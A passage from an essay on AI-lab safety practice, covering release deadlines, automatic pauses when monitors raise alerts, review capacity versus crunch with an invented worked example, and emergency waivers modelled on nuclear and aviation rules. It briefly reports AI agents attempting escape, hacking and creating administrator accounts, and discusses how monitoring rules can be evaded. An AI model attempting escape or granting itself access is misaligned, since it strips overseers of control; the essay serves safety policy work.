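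"Haste" is too vague to enforce, so the rule would need to be more specific. A company might require the final report to reach decision-makers five working days before they meet, and postpone the release if any serious question is still open. The second requirement matters more, because it makes the people who want to launch responsible for getting the question answered. If the release went ahead unless somebody objected, an evaluator with an odd result and no time to investigate it would have to persuade the decision-makers to stop.

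OpenAI's rule is to pause a model when a serious alert goes unresolved for 30 minutes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI says it depends on the staff who answer the pager. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes a procedure that calls on staff to act. If nobody answers the pager, or someone answers and hesitates, the activity that triggered the alert continues.

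A model could also carry on for an hour, counting the time before the alert goes out, even if everyone follows the procedure. According to Nolan, Anthropic has built a tool that blocks a suspected escape attempt and ends the task before alerting a person. OpenAI also has a monitor for long tasks that can pause a session by itself and ask the user to examine it. The weakness of this monitor is that it relies on the user, who started the task and probably wants it finished.

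A fully automatic pause protects people who monitor models at night, because safety doesn't depend on how alert they are. But it will also stop harmless work, and staff who keep losing runs to false alarms will ask engineers to make the detectors less sensitive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

Staff under pressure could get around OpenAI's rule by dismissing alarms too quickly as false. They could also mark fewer alerts as serious, or could leave some activity unmonitored, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. To discourage quick dismissals, a company could have a colleague on another shift reopen a random sample of dismissed alarms the next day.

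A rule for releases would be easier to evade. Managers could send the report on time with a draft in place of the results, or call the launch a "preview" that doesn't need full approval. They could also announce the date before the meeting, which would make the five days of reading a formality.

### A release pace tied to review capacity

A company could also agree never to release more than its reviewers can check properly while working normal hours. This would especially protect the review of training environments, where new work arrives every week and there is no single launch date that would make a backlog obvious. Anthropic in effect followed such a rule for about a month when it froze changes to its environments.

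An invented example shows why this matters more than the hours people work. Engineers make 30 changes before a release, and one in ten has a serious defect. At normal hours, reviewers can check 20 changes and miss 10% of the defects in them. In a crunch, they can check all 30 but miss 30% of the defects.

| Arrangement | Changes reviewed | Defects missed in review | Defects in unreviewed changes | Defects released |
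|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hours, same staff, everything released | 20 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Crunch, same staff | 30 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Normal hours, half as many staff again | 30 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Normal hours, same staff, only reviewed changes released | 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

These numbers are averages over many such releases. If the company sends its reviewers home on time and releases everything anyway, it lets through more defects than it would in a crunch. The ten unread changes contain one defect on average, which is more than rested reading prevents. Exempting reviewers without adding staff lets through fewer defects than crunch only if tired reviewers would miss more than 40% of the three expected defects, or 1.2.

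That would mean missing four times as many defects as they do when rested, which is more than the experiments on fatigue suggest. If errors rose by 36%, as they did in the Boston hospital trial, reviewers in crunch would miss 13.6% of defects and let through only about 0.4. If their miss rate doubled, as the error rate nearly did among the interns who read heart traces after a night on duty, they would let through 0.6. On these figures, advocates of intensity are right to object to an exemption that only shortens hours.

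The reviewers could catch more defects by reading the riskiest changes first. If they chose at random, their 20 changes would contain two of the three defects on average. To match the crunching team, which misses 30% of defects, their selection would need to contain about 2.3 of the three on average, or 78%. An experienced team might manage that, but changes that look harmless sometimes contain defects.

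Adding staff lets the company release all 30 changes without reviewing them less carefully. Holding back the ten unread changes lets through slightly fewer defects, but only because the company releases fewer changes. Either way, reviewers miss a defect in 1% of the changes released. Holding back the ten also delays nine sound changes to stop one with a defect. That may be worthwhile if the defect could let a model attack someone's computers, and may not be if it would only annoy users.

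The example covers only one release. If engineers keep making 30 changes per release and ten go unread each time, the queue reaches 60 after six releases, or three full rounds of reviewing. Holding changes back works for long only if the engineers slow down too. The crunching reviewers also start the next round tired, so their 30% may not stay at 30%.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped runs in its research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided one by one which runs could resume. In August 2026 a significant number were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because a general freeze also stops researchers from studying the problem that caused it.

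The main weakness of such a rule is that people can stretch the definitions of "change" and "review". Engineers can bundle five changes into one or call a change too minor to need checking. Managers can shorten the checklist until the same people get through 30 changes in a normal week. They can also count AI reviewers as extra capacity, which might be justified, but the company would first have to plant known defects among the changes and measure how many the AI misses. The same test would also provide real figures to replace the invented 10% and 30% in the example.

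A company that ties its releases to its reviewers also risks falling behind a rival that doesn't. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary, Nolan reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the companies' recent pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A company can adopt the other three protections by itself without giving up much, but this one could delay it by months and so depends much more on what rivals do.

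### Missed decisions and bottlenecks

A rota would partly solve the problem of engineers making decisions while exempt staff are at home for the weekend. If one member of a team of six is on duty each weekend and takes two weekdays off afterwards, everyone works one weekend in six and nobody's hours rise. But the person on duty won't understand every colleague's work, so they need the power to put off a decision until Monday, when the others are back.

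People earn standing with their colleagues by working through a hard month together, and a rota can't replace that. An engineer on her fourth working weekend may resent an evaluator who leaves at six, and may be less likely to mention that something in the new model looked strange. The resentment would probably be milder if the exemption applied to tasks rather than departments. An engineer who agreed to review changes for a release would then get the same limit on her hours as the evaluator, just as the nuclear rules cover anyone who takes on a listed duty.

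Safety staff who keep normal hours may also delay everyone else. That is partly the purpose, since a check that can never delay anything is of little use. But managers look for ways around a queue that never gets shorter, and a company that keeps its safety team small is likely to have one. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A small team can't grow by half within a month, so a company has to hire reviewers well before it needs them.

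The NRC has a similar problem. It is speeding up its reviews of new reactors while losing staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. It now lets applicants reuse test data from government programmes so that each review takes less work, and it says its safety standards haven't changed. Bradley Crowell, one of its commissioners, told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". He warned that the remaining staff would at some point be "asked to do more than they have ability". The example of the 30 changes assumes that new reviewers are as good as the old ones, which Crowell's warning suggests is optimistic.

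### Emergencies and volunteers

An exemption from crunch shouldn't stop anyone from responding to a break-in at three in the morning. Under the nuclear rules, plants don't have to follow the limits on working hours during declared emergencies, and at other times a manager can waive them for a particular worker. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 26.207 Waivers and exceptions* requires the manager to decide that the extra work is necessary to prevent or reduce a "condition adverse to safety", or to keep the site secure. A supervisor must then assess the worker face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and consider their hours over at least the past 14 days. The plant must write down its reasons for the waiver.

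By that test, OpenAI's staff could have worked through the night to remove the administrator accounts its agents had created. Neither a launch date nor a list of tests that managers had known about for weeks would qualify, because plants should use waivers only for circumstances they couldn't reasonably have controlled.

Some advocates of intensity would answer that a less careful rival is a condition adverse to safety, so the race counts as an emergency. But the race has no end date. American railways let the crew of a wreck or relief train work up to four extra hours a day in an emergency, and under the Code of Federal Regulations the emergency ends when the track is clear. A company could likewise require whoever declares an emergency to say in advance what will end it.

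Managers who can waive a limit will be tempted to do so often. The Code of Federal Regulations requires nuclear plants to give the regulator a yearly summary of the waivers under which people worked. An AI developer could at least publish the number of waivers it grants. Real incidents might explain a dozen waivers over a year, but would be unlikely to explain a dozen in the two weeks before a launch.

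Permanent urgency also crowds out work that has no deadline. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter saw this at the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most advanced models. They wrote that its staff were exceptional but "constantly have to meet urgent deadlines", so nobody had the job of studying where AI was heading. They recommended a separate unit for this. A frontier developer could do the same for open-ended safety research, which the four protections otherwise do little to help, by keeping a few researchers off the launch rota.

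Aviation law doesn't let crew members fly as many hours as they want. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations*, no airline may schedule a crew member for more than 100 hours of flying in 28 days, and no crew member may accept an assignment that would exceed that limit. Passengers bear much of the risk of a tired pilot's mistake, and they never agreed to it. Many people in AI want to work long hours, and stopping them may seem patronising, but the people whom a badly tested model might harm also bear much of the risk without having agreed to it.

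It is also hard to tell how freely people choose their hours. The staff in the Berkeley study of AI tools extended their working day "often without being asked", according to an extract in beSpacific's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* (2026). Many found the extra work rewarding, but the researchers warned that it could tire people and worsen their decisions, and that people might not notice how much their workload had grown.

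However, limits can make life worse for the people they protect. The Federal Register (2011) reports that in 2010 the NEI, which represents the American nuclear industry, complained that the rules on days off interfered with "safety-beneficial practices" and harmed workers' quality of life. The industry had a financial interest in looser rules, but a worker might well prefer two hard weeks and a long break to a fixed number of days off each week. In 2011 the NRC allowed for such schedules by letting plants use the 54-hour average instead.

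AI developers could leave people even more freedom by requiring them to be rested only for tasks where a mistake could reach the public. Buck, the commenter who defended obsessive 60-hour weeks, was thinking of people who do their best work that way. One of them could spend 70 hours a week looking for new signs of deception in a model, as long as a well-rested colleague read the release transcripts.
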